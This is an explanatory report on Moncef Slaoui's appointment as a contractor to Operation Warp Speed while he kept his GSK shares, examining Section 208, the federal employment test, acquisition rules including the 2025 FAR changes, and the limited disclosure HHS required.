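# Conflicts of interest when industry insiders lead government emergency programs

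## The vaccine adviser's appointment and the rules it avoided

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence how someone performs a public duty, whether or not it does. Such conflicts are especially acute in emergencies, because officials who have to choose between vaccines, rescue a bank or respond to a dangerous failure in an AI system need people who know the industry from the inside, and those people often own shares in it and expect to work in it again. Congress passed the main American criminal statute on such conflicts in 1962. In May 2020 the Trump administration recruited Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, as chief scientific adviser to its COVID-19 vaccine program. It hired him as a contractor, which in its view exempted him from the statute, and he kept about $10 million of shares in a company that the program later funded.

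### Operation Warp Speed and its chief adviser

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. Its goal, according to the HHS fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, was 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. The program backed several vaccines at once and paid for factories before trials had shown that any of them worked, so taxpayers carried the loss if a candidate failed. Officials picked 14 candidates from more than 100 and planned to narrow them to about seven, so much of the job was choosing which companies to pay. Congress directed almost $10 billion to the effort, and by the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's auditing arm. The health and defense secretaries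 oversaw the program. Under them, Slaoui served as chief adviser and Gustave Perna, a four-star general, as chief operating officer. Fortune (2020) reported just before the announcement that Slaoui would work as a volunteer.

Slaoui is an immunologist who spent three decades at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the British drug maker, and rose to run its vaccines business. His teams developed vaccines against cervical cancer, malaria and shingles. He retired in 2017 with nearly 500,000 GSK shares, according to KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed’s Quest to Defeat COVID*. That year he joined the board of Moderna, then a young biotechnology company, and Medicxi, a European venture capital firm that invests in drug developers. By the spring of 2020, Moderna had one of the leading COVID-19 vaccine candidates, and Slaoui held options on 137,168 of its shares, worth roughly $7 million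 the day before his appointment.

In WSHU's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges*, the National Public Radio reporter Sydney Lupkin listed his other posts: an advisory role at Brii Biosciences and board seats at Artizan, Clasado, ViceBio and Lonza, which had agreed to help manufacture Moderna's vaccine. HHS told her that he had left every board "with even the appearance of conflict." But in an October 2020 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2020), four Democratic members of Congress wrote that he reportedly still held leadership positions at Medicxi, at the vaccine company SutroVax and at Galvani Bioelectronics, a firm that GSK mostly owns.

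The main dates run as follows.

- 29 April 2020: Moderna granted Slaoui options on a further 18,270 shares, thirteen days after HHS had made up to $483 million available to the company. He later told KFF Health News that he was not yet talking to the government about a job, and that leaving the board canceled these options.
- 6 May: HHS Secretary Alex Azar offered him the post, by Slaoui's account. HHS declined to confirm the timing.
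- 15 May: President Trump announced the appointment in the White House Rose Garden, and Slaoui resigned from Moderna's board. The National Institutes of Health awarded a contract the same day to Advanced Decision Vectors, the consulting firm that would engage him, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.
- 18 May: Slaoui's own contract took effect. Moderna had just announced encouraging early trial results, and the value of his older options reached $9.1 million.
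- 20 May: He sold his Moderna holdings, HHS said.
- 31 July: HHS announced an award to GSK and its French partner Sanofi, worth up to $2.1 billion, for their joint vaccine.
- 30 October: HHS released his contract, after months of questions from reporters, campaigners and members of Congress.
- 12 January 2021: Slaoui submitted his resignation.

Slaoui confirmed on CNBC that the incoming Biden administration had asked for his resignation, Fierce Pharma reported. He had resigned by mid-January and said he would stay 30 days to help with the handover, but reports differ on when that period would end. The local broadcaster KJRH put his last day at about 12 February, while FDAnews counted the 30 days from 21 January, the day after the inauguration, which would mean he left in late February.

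### Money, career and loyalty

The most obvious conflict was financial. Representative James Clyburn, who chaired the House subcommittee, obtained a statement of Slaoui's holdings dated 16 May 2020, which listed securities in Moderna, GSK and Lonza (Clyburn, 2020, letter to the consulting firm). Of these, Slaoui kept only the GSK stake. He told the *New York Times* that October that he relied on the dividends for a steady retirement income. Decisions that helped or hurt GSK could therefore affect his personal finances.

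The prospect of a future job can influence an official as much as a shareholding can, and it is harder for outsiders to see. An executive on a short government posting usually expects to return to the industry. Slaoui said as he was leaving that it was time to "go back to my private life and private business." Someone with those plans has a reason not to disappoint the companies and investors who may be their next employers or partners, even if no one has promised them anything.

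Loyalty to former colleagues can create a conflict of interest without any payment. After thirty years at one firm, a scientist knows its people, trusts its methods and may in good faith read its data more generously than a stranger's. Long acquaintance can also make a scientist more skeptical, since an insider knows which of the firm's projects have disappointed. In a podcast interview quoted by ProPublica, Slaoui said it was "extremely painful" that anybody would think he took the job to enrich himself or his former colleagues. Selling his GSK shares would have ended the financial conflict but left those over career and loyalty largely unchanged.

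### Why bias does not have to be proved

Slaoui usually defended himself by citing his character. He said he had "a personal compass in ethics" and that people who knew him knew it. That may well be true, but conflict-of-interest rules apply to any adviser who owns something whose value a decision could change, whatever the adviser's character. An ethics officer can check for such a conflict on the first day by comparing a list of the adviser's assets with a list of pending decisions.

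Bias is far harder to prove. Outsiders cannot see people's motives, and people are not always clear about their own, which is why the four lawmakers wrote that Slaoui might "either consciously or unconsciously" avoid decisions that threatened GSK's dividend. In 2020 nobody yet knew which vaccine technologies would work, so a scientist who owned no shares could have recommended the GSK vaccine in good faith. Whether a recommendation turned out well or badly would therefore not have shown whether the adviser was biased. Proof would also tend to come after the government had signed the contract and spent the money.

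Judging conflicts of interest by position flags people whose judgment is sound, and in a small specialty it may flag nearly everyone. Jacob Frenkel, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told KFF Health News that conflicts ultimately depend on the mindset of the people responsible. He added that the public wants to rely on a medical product without having to wonder about the motive behind a recommendation. Both remarks seem right, and they explain why a rule about position can be fair without accusing anybody. The lawmakers wrote that they were not attacking Slaoui's character, and Slaoui agreed in the *Times* interview that "there could be a conflict of interest and it should be investigated."

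### Section 208, element by element

The criminal law on the subject is Section 208 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. A person violates it only if each of these elements is present:

1. The person is an officer or employee of the executive branch or of an independent federal agency. (Congress also named Federal Reserve bank directors and District of Columbia officials.) Special government employees, whom an agency retains for no more than 130 days in any 365, are expressly included.
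2. The person takes part "personally and substantially," in an official capacity. The ways of taking part are "decision, approval, disapproval, recommendation, the rendering of advice, investigation, or otherwise."
3. The subject is a particular matter, such as a contract, an application, a claim or a request for a ruling.
4. Someone on a fixed list has a financial interest in that matter. The list consists of the official, a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organization that the official serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job.
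5. The official knows of the interest.

The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the statute for federal agencies, adds a condition to the fourth element. Its guidance page *18 U.S.C. § 208* requires a close causal link between the government matter and the financial interest, so a remote or speculative effect on a share price is not enough. The official has to know about the shares, but the statute does not require an intent to favor them, a biased decision, a profit, or a loss to the government.

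The words "recommendation" and "the rendering of advice" matter most for a chief adviser. HHS defended the arrangement by pointing out that Slaoui did not commit the government to any spending, since a board that included the health and defense secretaries approved the investments each week. Slaoui made the same argument in the *Times* interview, saying that he was not a decision-maker, though he conceded "significant influence." A federal employee could not have relied on the board's final vote as a defense. Suppose an employee with Slaoui's holdings had advised the board to fund the Sanofi and GSK vaccine. The award is a contract, the advice counts as taking part, the shares are a financial interest that the employee knew about, and an award of up to $2.1 billion for one of the company's own products is at least a strong candidate for the causal link. The distinction between advising and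 deciding helped Slaoui only because he was a contractor, and whether his work fitted that status is a separate legal question.

Of the three sources of conflict, Section 208 covers only money directly. It covers a future career only once the official is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement for one, so a general hope of returning to the industry falls outside it. It does not cover ties to former colleagues or employers. If Slaoui had stayed on Moderna's board, the law would have treated Moderna's interests like his own, but his thirty years at GSK, apart from his shares in the company, would not have triggered it.

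### The remedies and the dilemma

Ethics officials have four standard ways of dealing with a conflict:

- Disclosure: the official reports holdings, income and positions, so that other people can see the conflict.
- Recusal: the official stays out of any decision that touches the interest.
- Divestiture: the official sells or gives up the asset.
- Waiver: an authorized official gives written permission to take part despite the interest.

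Slaoui sold his Moderna holdings and resigned from boards. He would not sell his GSK shares, "because that's my retirement," and said he would not take the job under the rules for federal employees, ProPublica reported. A federal employee with his holdings would have had to divest or step aside from the decisions that posed a conflict, according to WSHU.

Recusal would have been awkward because ranking vaccines was a large part of what the government wanted Slaoui to do, and he could not easily have ranked GSK's vaccine against the others if he could not discuss GSK. For an ordinary waiver, the appointing official would have had to state in writing, before Slaoui took part, that his stake of about $10 million was not "so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his service. Congress provided a more lenient test, under which the need for a person's services can outweigh the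 conflict, but only for special government employees who sit on formal advisory committees.

HHS argued that it had little choice. Assistant Secretary Sarah Arbes wrote to Clyburn in September 2020 that the pool of qualified people was very small, and that it was "virtually impossible" to find experienced candidates with no financial interest in companies making vaccines, treatments or related products. This is a good argument for hiring somebody from the industry, but a weaker one for letting that person keep the shares, because an expert who arrives with a conflict can sell, as Slaoui did with Moderna. The four lawmakers said that they would have had no objection to his serving if he had resolved his conflicts. The administration's choice in May 2020 was narrower than the one Arbes described. It could insist on the employee rules and lose the candidate it wanted, or find a way to engage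 him while he kept his GSK shares. It chose to engage him through a contract with a consulting firm, which let him keep the shares.

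## Contractor status and whether it fitted the job

The contract with the consulting firm Advanced Decision Vectors (ADV) kept Slaoui outside Section 208 only if he was legally a contractor, and not just labeled one. His critics argued that he was a federal employee, whatever HHS called him. They also argued that if he was a contractor, he had more authority than acquisition law allows a contractor to have. Both arguments are serious, but neither is certain to succeed.

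### Three routes into federal work

An agency that wants an outsider's help can hire the person as a regular employee or a special government employee, or contract for the person's services. Congress created the special government employee category for experts who serve briefly. The Office of Government Ethics has explained that the government sometimes cannot get the expertise it needs if experts must give up their private careers for a temporary post. *COVID-19 Vaccine Czar Moncef Slaoui Should Be Classified as a Special Government Employee* (Holman and Jorge, 2020) quotes that explanation and lists the ethics rules from which special government employees are exempt. Craig Holman lobbied for the consumer group Public Citizen, and Margarida Jorge directed the campaign Lower Drug Prices Now.

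| | Regular employee | Special government employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of service | More than 130 days expected in any 365 | No more than 130 days in any 365 | Whatever the contract provides |
| Section 208 | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Financial disclosure | Public report for senior officials | Public or confidential report, depending on the post and the days served | Only what the contract requires |
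| Limits on outside earned income | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Limits on pay for teaching and writing | Apply | Usually do not apply | Do not apply |
| Ban on representing private clients in federal matters | Applies | Applies in part | Generally does not apply |
| Limits on lobbying former colleagues after leaving | Apply | Apply in lighter form | Generally do not apply |
| Inherently governmental functions | May perform them | May perform them | May not perform them |

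The differences between the two kinds of employee mostly concern outside work. The Department of Justice, for example, forbids lawyers it hires as regular employees to represent private clients in any matter in which the United States is a party or has a direct and substantial interest. An expert who serves for a few weeks and then returns to a practice or a laboratory could hardly follow all the rules for regular employees. Section 208 makes no such allowance for special government employees, so even as one, Slaoui would have needed a written waiver to keep his GSK shares and advise on GSK's vaccine.

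The 130-day limit depends on an estimate the agency makes at the start. The Department of Justice's *Conflict of Interest* (1977), a legal opinion on informal presidential advisers, required a good-faith estimate that the person would perform official duties on no more than 130 of the next 365 days. Anyone the agency expects to serve longer is a regular employee. The Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* cites a federal regulation under which employee status continues on days off, but adds that an adviser's status can still be uncertain.

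Slaoui's contract took effect on 18 May 2020 and was due to end the following March, according to KFF Health News. Someone who worked five days a week from that date would have passed 130 days during November and 160 by 12 January, when he submitted his resignation, even excluding federal holidays. So if HHS expected him to work full time for the length of the contract, he did not fit the special government employee category, and the proper alternative to contracting was regular employment. In an August 2020 letter to Azar, three Democratic members of Congress, Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal (2020), demanded that HHS bring him on as a special government employee, which may have been asking for too little.

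### What HHS bought from the consulting firm

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, placed an order with ADV, a small firm in Alexandria, Virginia, and ADV engaged Slaoui as a consultant, so he had no direct contract with NIH. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis told ADV in August 2020 that the order was for expert advice on developing and mass-producing COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and on coordination among the health agencies. It was a delivery order, which an agency places under a contract it already has with a firm. This may explain how NIH could issue it on the day of Trump's announcement.

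NIH committed $100,000 on that first day and another $511,500 two weeks later. ProPublica's *Advanced Decision Vectors LLC*, a page of federal contract data, lists four more additions under the same description, which brought the total to about $2 million by the end of 2020. The firm's overall total of $3.75 million includes separate work, such as support for a public vaccination campaign. The order covered Slaoui and three other advisers. Carlo de Notaristefani had run global operations at the drug maker Teva, and William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan had both worked for Pfizer.

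News reports put Slaoui's own fee at $1, but the contract HHS released in October 2020 provided for a lump sum of $1,000, plus reasonable food and lodging and coach-class travel. HHS told National Public Radio (NPR) that he never intended to invoice ADV for the $1,000, and that he would give it to NIH for research if contracting law forced the firm to pay him. Warren said his "meager salary" showed how much he valued being able to keep his investments. She may be right about his motive, but the size of the fee does not affect his legal status. Congress defined special government employees to include people who serve "with or without compensation," so HHS could have appointed him as one without pay.

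It is unclear what ADV contributed beyond the paperwork. HHS described the firm as a participant in the 8(a) program, through which the Small Business Administration helps small firms with disadvantaged owners win federal contracts. In a second letter that August, Warren and colleagues asked the firm what services it was providing, whether there had been a bidding process, and whether a government official had directed it to hire Slaoui. Neither ADV nor HHS had replied by late October, according to a further letter from Warren and colleagues. By Slaoui's account, Azar offered him the post on 6 May, nine days before NIH placed the order. A consulting firm usually finds its own consultants and offers them to the client, but these dates suggest that the government found Slaoui and then used ADV to engage him.

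### The employment test

Congress wrote Section 208 for officers and employees but did not define either word in Title 18, the criminal code. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice, takes the definitions from the civil service laws at 5 U.S.C. 2104 and 2105. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether Conflict of Interest Laws Apply to a Person* (2005) sets out the resulting test, which has three parts:

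- Appointment: a federal official, acting in an official capacity, appoints the person in the civil service.
- Federal function: the person performs a federal function under the authority of a law or an executive act.
- Supervision: the person works under the supervision of a federal official.

A person must meet all three parts of the test to count as an officer or employee. In practice, the test separates people who do the government's work from people who only talk to it or sell to it.

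The 1977 opinion shows how the federal function part works, using the case of a "Mr. A," who spoke with the president by telephone almost every day about a wide range of policies. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that these talks, however frequent, did not make him an employee, because the relationship was personal. They added that nobody would regard the president's wife as an employee for discussing government business with him daily. But Mr. A had also called and chaired meetings of agency staff about a social issue, and had taken on much of the job of coordinating the administration's work on it. The lawyers had no doubt that this was a governmental function. They advised that he be formally appointed for that work and take an oath of office.

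The 2005 opinion reached the opposite conclusion about Fred Thompson, a former senator who had offered to help a Supreme Court nominee through confirmation. He would answer to the nominee, would not speak for the government, and would not call or chair meetings of its staff. He would have no government office, and the government would not pay him or cover his expenses. The Office of Legal Counsel found that he met none of the three parts.

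Slaoui was much closer to Mr. A than to Thompson, and he clearly performed a federal function. He led the scientific side of a multibillion-dollar federal program and spoke for it in public, including on HHS's own podcast. Holman and Jorge wrote that his duties were "very specific and focused on a singular mission," a description that fits a government post.

Supervision is a matter of degree, and it mainly serves to distinguish employees from independent contractors. In 1977, the Justice Department's lawyers wrote that someone who carries out a study with their own judgment and resources, then hands the finished product to the agency, is probably a contractor. They considered a person probably an employee if they work on government premises under the direction of officials and do work that employees normally do. The 2005 opinion lists further signs of employment, such as the government setting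 the person's hours, covering their expenses, and having the power to dismiss them.

Slaoui helped run a program from week to week, under two cabinet secretaries, rather than delivering a finished product, and the NIH order paid for his travel. He resigned when the incoming Biden administration asked him to. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the power to end someone's service a key indicator of supervision, though any client can also end a consulting contract. Slaoui told the *New York Times* in October 2020 that before taking the job he had insisted on being "empowered with no interference," which looks more like the position of an independent professional than of a subordinate. But the Office of Legal Counsel has also noted that professionals may need less supervision than other workers to count as employees, and few senior officials have a superior who directs their daily work. Slaoui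 probably met this part of the test too.

### The missing appointment

HHS's case was strongest on the question of appointment. The 1977 opinion quotes Bayless Manning, a scholar of conflict-of-interest laws, on the formalities that usually mark a government consultant as an employee: a formal appointment, a place on the agency's personnel roster, a personnel file, and an oath. HHS described a different arrangement, telling the lawmakers in its July 2020 reply that it had "procured Dr. Slaoui's expertise via a government contract."

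If the lack of an appointment always settled the matter, however, an agency could exempt anyone from the criminal conflict-of-interest laws by declining to appoint them. The Justice Department's lawyers addressed this in 1977, writing that an identifiable act of appointment "may not be absolutely essential" where the parties had omitted it to avoid those laws. They thought the same might be true where there was a "firm mutual understanding" that a relatively formal relationship existed. The Office of Legal Counsel repeated both exceptions in 2005 and explained why neither applied to Thompson. He also failed the other parts of the test, so the lack of an appointment had not changed the result.

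The lack of an appointment may well have decided whether Section 208 applied to Slaoui. If he performed a federal function under federal supervision, nothing else exempted him. He had refused to serve if he had to sell his GSK shares, which is good evidence of why nobody appointed him.

In *Complaint to HHS and OPM Re: Slaoui Employment Status*, an August 2020 request for a ruling, Holman and Jorge relied on the exception for mutual understanding. They argued that a signed contract to help lead a government program showed a formal relationship. This seems the weaker of the available arguments, since both sides had agreed to a contractor relationship. But according to Clyburn, Slaoui's statement of holdings, on HHS letterhead, refers to him as "the employee." The word could have meant an employee of the contractor, so it proves little by itself.

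HHS could have given two answers. First, its purpose was at least partly speed, and the exception for avoidance may not apply where an agency had another good reason to use a contract. Second, the exception is tentative, because "may not be absolutely essential" is weaker than a finding that an agency can never gain from omitting an appointment, and under the 2005 opinion all three parts are still necessary. Both documents are advice from government lawyers, and a court could read the statutes differently.

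Agencies have the clearest choice under 5 U.S.C. 3109, which lets them bring in experts and consultants for temporary or intermittent work. Holman and Jorge quoted a fact sheet from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, under which experts appointed under that section are federal civil service employees. But the government's acquisition rules also cite Section 3109 as an example of a law that authorizes personal services contracts, under which officials direct the contractor's staff as if they were employees. An expert whom the agency appoints is therefore an employee, but if the agency goes through a firm, the expert's status is left open and contractor rules apply unless someone with the power to object does so.

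The people best placed to object to Slaoui's contractor arrangement worked for HHS, the department that wanted to engage him, and they had already approved it. Slaoui said that HHS's career ethics officers had determined that his contractor status, along with his divestitures and resignations, put him in compliance. HHS's inspector general had suggested that HHS and OPM might be the right bodies to consider his status, so Holman and Jorge wrote to them.

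### Advice and authority

If Slaoui was a contractor, he was barred from performing inherently governmental functions, and HHS said that ADV's contract repeated the ban. A 1998 act of Congress defines these functions to include binding the United States to act "by contract, policy, regulation, authorization, order, or otherwise," and advancing its economic interests by managing contracts. Warren and colleagues told Azar that they could not conceive of a chief adviser doing the job without performing any of these duties. They did not mention that the act normally excludes giving advice and recommendations to officials, which is what HHS said Slaoui was doing.

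HHS drew the line in its reply of July 2020. Slaoui would not make decisions about licensing products, awarding grants or awarding federal contracts, and he would not make decisions "that are reserved to federal officials." The board that included the health and defense secretaries approved each investment. In the *Times* interview that October, Slaoui too said he was "not a decision-maker," but his description of the work went further than HHS's:

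- He had wanted "to not have to deal with the bureaucracy and just drive through it."
- He described scientists meeting as a group: "We're sitting together, and we're making these decisions, these choices."
- The members of the group listened to each other and came to a common view, he said, and then "We make that decision. We progress."
- He agreed with the interviewer that he could persuade people to direct money in ways that might benefit him.

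Warren and colleagues wrote to him that month that these were "not the descriptions of a mere outside consultant." They thought his words also cast doubt on whether HHS's July letter had been truthful. The interview is more ambiguous than they allowed. Scientists who agree on a recommendation often call it a decision, and a board that can reject the recommendation still has the legal power to decide. But neither secretary was a vaccine scientist, and a board in that position may approve whatever its experts recommend. HHS's statement to NPR about the board gave no example of a recommendation that the board had rejected or changed. Without the board's minutes, an outsider cannot tell whether its approval was a real check.

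Acquisition law distinguishes advising from deciding because its rules exist to keep government power in the hands of officials, and an official who can freely reject advice is still in control. Section 208, by contrast, exists to keep private financial interests out of government work at every stage. Congress listed advice among the ways of taking part because a self-interested recommendation can do as much damage as a self-interested decision. Warren and colleagues made the same point to Azar when they called the distinction "irrelevant" under the criminal statute.

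The two bodies of law together favored HHS. Slaoui could be a contractor because he only advised, and the law that would otherwise have covered his advice did not apply to contractors like him. HHS could therefore rebut the charge that it had misused a contract by stating that he committed no federal money, but this did not address the concern about his GSK shares.

If Slaoui made decisions that belong to officials, HHS broke the acquisition rules by letting him, but that would not automatically have brought him under Section 208. Whether he was an employee would still have depended on the employment test, although evidence that he exercised government power would have helped to meet the part about federal function.

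### A standard contract for an unusual job

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, gave the best defense of the arrangement. He told NPR that the terms raised no red flags, that the agreement had "the standard sorts of protections" for consultants on federal contracts, and that such contracts were not unusual for someone with Slaoui's expertise when time was short. He also thought a contract was probably quicker than hiring Slaoui and putting him through the government's ethics process. Speed was important in May 2020 because HHS wanted its first vaccine doses within eight months.

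Turner limited his judgment to the agreement "on its own," and he noted that its statement of work was quite short. That is the part of a contract that describes the job, so little on paper separated advising the program from leading it. A contract can have normal consulting terms even if the work goes beyond consulting. The need for speed also does not explain why Slaoui stayed a contractor until January. HHS could have given him a short contract in May and appointed him after the ethics review, but he would then have had to deal with his GSK shares.

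Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, objected to the job itself. "You can't have a contractor supervising government officials," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Trump's Vaccine Chief Picks His Own Former Employer*. He stated the rule correctly. Clyburn's subcommittee raised the same issue with ADV, citing federal regulations that restrict using contractors to make policy decisions or to direct and control federal employees.

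Whether Slaoui supervised officials is less certain. Public Citizen's letters called him a co-leader of the program, alongside General Perna, but Holman and Jorge wrote only that he "likely" would be instructing others. HHS said he supported the program's federal leaders. A scientist can dominate a program through expertise without giving orders, and Perna, as chief operating officer, could give them. Shaub's objection would be decisive if officials reported to Slaoui or took instructions from him. If they only deferred to him, he was within the rule, though his influence on the program could have been just as great.

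Contractor status also made Slaoui hard to supervise. If HHS officials supervised him closely, his contract looked like one for personal services and he looked like an employee, but if they left him alone, as he had asked, they risked handing government power to a contractor. An agency can manage both risks when it buys a study or a computer system, because officials can specify the product and check it on delivery. That is much harder with someone the agency wants to lead, which is the best reason to think contractor status did not fit the job.

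### The acquisition rules since 2025

The Trump administration has since rewritten the rules on service contracts. An April 2025 executive order directed officials to simplify the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing. The council in charge of the FAR publishes model text one part at a time, and agencies adopt it through "class deviations," authorized departures from the codified regulation. Agencies generally have 30 days to issue their own, according to *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, adopted the new Part 37, on service contracts, effective 3 November 2025. GSA's version is to remain in effect until the agency rescinds it or the FAR incorporates it (Koses, 2025, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 37*).

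The new Part 37, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the main prohibitions. Agencies may not contract for personal services unless a statute specifically authorizes it, and they may not award contracts for inherently governmental functions. They may buy advice when it is essential to their mission, but not for policy-making, decision-making or managerial work that is the direct responsibility of agency officials.

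An agency may not hire contractors to evaluate proposals for an initial contract award unless its head determines that neither it nor any other agency has qualified people readily available. This restriction, which comes from a statute rather than the overhaul, is closely relevant to an adviser who helps choose suppliers. Federally funded research centers are exempt, and other laws can authorize exceptions. The restriction matches HHS's claim about the shortage of experts because it lets an agency rely on scarcity if its head makes a formal finding.

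The regulation now gives less guidance on how to recognize a personal services contract. The old text listed six factors, such as whether the work takes place on a government site, whether the government supplies the main tools and equipment, and whether civil servants do comparable work. The new text replaces the list with a short description. A personal services contract exists when the government supervises or controls a contractor's staff, or appears to, as if they were its own employees. Continuous control over "multiple contractor personnel" is frequently a key indicator, which is awkward to apply to a single senior adviser. Koses expected the old factors to reappear in the FAR Companion, a best-practice guide for material that no statute requires, where contracting officers could still consult them. But critics who want to show that an agency broke the rules will have less binding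 text to cite.

The new Part 37 also sets stricter-sounding duties for contracts close to government decision-making, though Koses traced most of them to the old regulation. Agencies must give special oversight to contracts for recommendations that can influence official decisions, and must assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractors who start doing officials' work. Contractors must identify themselves as contractors in meetings where their status might be unclear, unless the agency decides that no confusion or harm would result. They must also disclose their involvement in the documents they produce. These rules would help most with an obscure consultant whom colleagues might mistake for an official. Everyone at Operation Warp Speed knew who Slaoui was, and the difficulty would have been finding an employee with the expertise and standing to oversee him.

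The rules on contractors' financial conflicts are in a different part of the FAR, Part 3. When the Department of Commerce (2025) introduced its version of the overhauled Part 3 that December, it reminded staff to keep reporting personal, financial or family relationships that could bias their work on a contract. Before the overhaul, the FAR also required some contractors to screen their own staff who helped with purchasing work close to the inherently governmental kind, such as deciding what to buy or evaluating proposals, and to keep anyone with a conflict off that work. Congress had ordered this rule by statute in 2008, so an overhaul meant to remove language that no statute requires gave agencies no obvious reason to drop it.

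Screening of that kind is the closest equivalent to Section 208 for contractors, but it relies on the firm to police its own consultant. A large consulting company with hundreds of interchangeable staff can move someone off a task that poses a conflict, but ADV could hardly have done that with the chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed.

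## What was disclosed, and who could check it

HHS held a statement of Slaoui's drug company securities dated 16 May 2020, the day after Trump announced his appointment, and his contract listed his board seats. But HHS published neither document at the time, and it announced the Sanofi and GSK award before outsiders could read either. Until they could, reporters and members of Congress had to rely on company filings, interviews and whatever HHS chose to tell them.

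### What federal employees report

Senior federal officials file a public report every year on Form 278e of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), listing the assets, income and other financial interests of themselves, their spouses and their dependent children. Nearly 27,000 people had to file one in 2020, according to FactCheck.org's *Q&A on Financial Disclosures by Government Scientists*. OGE posts the most senior appointees' reports on its website, but people have to request those of NIH officials. When FactCheck.org requested the 2019 report of Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease institute, it received 42 partly redacted pages after one business day. Others who requested the same report described different waiting times. The report also has gaps. For example, NIH scientists do not have to list royalties on inventions they made for the government, because those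 count as government income.

Less senior employees, and many special government employees, file a confidential report, usually OGE Form 450. They list assets worth more than $1,000, sources of income, debts above $10,000, positions they have held, and agreements with past or future employers. Agency officials read the report, which is not available to the public.

Two vaccine committees show how an agency can make a private disclosure form more useful. Outside experts who advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines file Form 450 and also declare their vaccine-related interests aloud at the start of every public meeting and before any vote. Those who advise the Food and Drug Administration fill in a new confidential report before each meeting, so officials can compare their interests with the products on the agenda.

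Neither report was required of Slaoui as a contractor, so HHS could use a form of its own.

### The form HHS used instead

Slaoui and the three other advisers engaged through ADV each completed HHS's *Financial Holdings and Non-Disclosure Statement* (2020). The copy that Carlo de Notaristefani signed on 28 May shows what the advisers had to report, which was less than either kind of employee would have.

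| | Public report (Form 278e) | Confidential report (Form 450) | HHS statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Yes, with values in broad bands | Those worth more than $1,000, without values | Names of drug and health companies in which the adviser owned vested securities, without values |
| Jobs and other positions | Yes | Yes | Only seats on boards of companies involved in COVID-19 products |
| Agreements with past or future employers | Yes | Yes | No |
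| Spouse and dependent children | Yes | Yes | On the cover page, but not in the lists of holdings |
| Who reviews it | Agency ethics officials, and OGE for some senior posts | Agency ethics officials | ADV decided which boards to list, and the government decided which companies were involved in COVID-19 products |
| Who can read it | Anyone, sometimes only on request | Agency officials | HHS and ADV |

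De Notaristefani's case shows how much an adviser could leave out while completing the form correctly. Under securities he entered only "Teva Pharmaceuticals Inc." KFF Health News found from corporate filings that he had owned 665,799 Teva shares that March. The filings also showed that he stepped down as head of global operations in October 2019 but was to stay at Teva until the end of June 2020 to help with the transition. He was working for Operation Warp Speed by May, so he may have been on Teva's staff while advising the government. The form's lists had no space for a job, and he had to report an employer only if it submitted information relevant to his government work.

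The form did not cover stock options, although executives often receive much of their pay in them. The form therefore did not require Slaoui to report his Moderna options, but he listed Moderna anyway. Jacob Frenkel, the former Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, called the agreement "poorly drafted" and said it should have barred advisers from exercising options while they were contractors.

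ADV was also an odd choice to decide which boards mattered, because it had no evident expertise in vaccines and had a commercial interest in keeping advisers whom HHS wanted. The contract documents, as WSHU described them, listed five of Slaoui's boards but apparently not SutroVax or Galvani, where Democratic lawmakers believed he still held leadership positions. An outsider could not tell whether he had left those companies or ADV had judged them irrelevant.

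The form required advisers to give up the listed board seats within 48 hours of being hired and barred them from buying more drug company securities during their service. They also had to tell ADV and the government's contracting officer in writing if a company they had an interest in submitted information relevant to their work. These notices were useful because the list of companies seeking federal money kept changing. However, they went only to ADV and HHS, so nobody else could check whether an adviser had sent one.

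A reasonable argument for keeping such forms private is that part-time experts may refuse to serve if they have to publish their family's finances, which is why the government has a confidential report, Form 450. But Form 450 is mainly for people with less power than Slaoui had, and HHS's form left out much of what Form 450 filers would have told their ethics officials.

### What came out, and when

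Slaoui told reporters within days of his appointment that he would keep his GSK shares, though he declined to say what they were worth. The terms on which HHS had agreed to let him keep them took much longer to become public.

Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal first wrote to HHS about Slaoui on 15 June. HHS replied on 30 July that his contract contained "robust supplemental contract provisions" on conflicts of interest, but refused to provide the contract or the text of those provisions. Warren and colleagues complained in their next letter, on 24 August, that nobody outside the administration could verify what HHS had told them.

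They were right to want the documents, because HHS's account of Slaoui's holdings was incomplete. ProPublica reported that HHS had said he had no additional stock in companies working on COVID-19 products. On 21 September, 128 days after the date on his statement, Clyburn's subcommittee disclosed that he had listed Lonza, Moderna's manufacturing partner, along with Moderna and GSK. He had left Lonza's board but kept his shares, according to ProPublica.

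Two days later, HHS told Clyburn that Slaoui had left Lonza's board before he received any equity in the company. That is hard to reconcile with Lonza's inclusion in a list of securities he held on 16 May, unless he had listed shares that Lonza owed him but had not yet delivered. The form gave no dates or amounts that could settle the matter. A small Lonza holding might not have affected his advice, but HHS could have avoided the argument by publishing its size.

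HHS released the contract on 30 October, 165 days after it took effect. WSHU reported that the release came after NPR asked for comment on letters from members of Congress seeking the contract. By then, most of the conflict-of-interest terms had come out through the subcommittee. The contract confirmed them but added little about Slaoui's work. Holman complained in an NPR broadcast carried by GPB that it "doesn't actually explain what it is he's doing." Readers could therefore compare his holdings with the program's suppliers, but not with a list of his duties.

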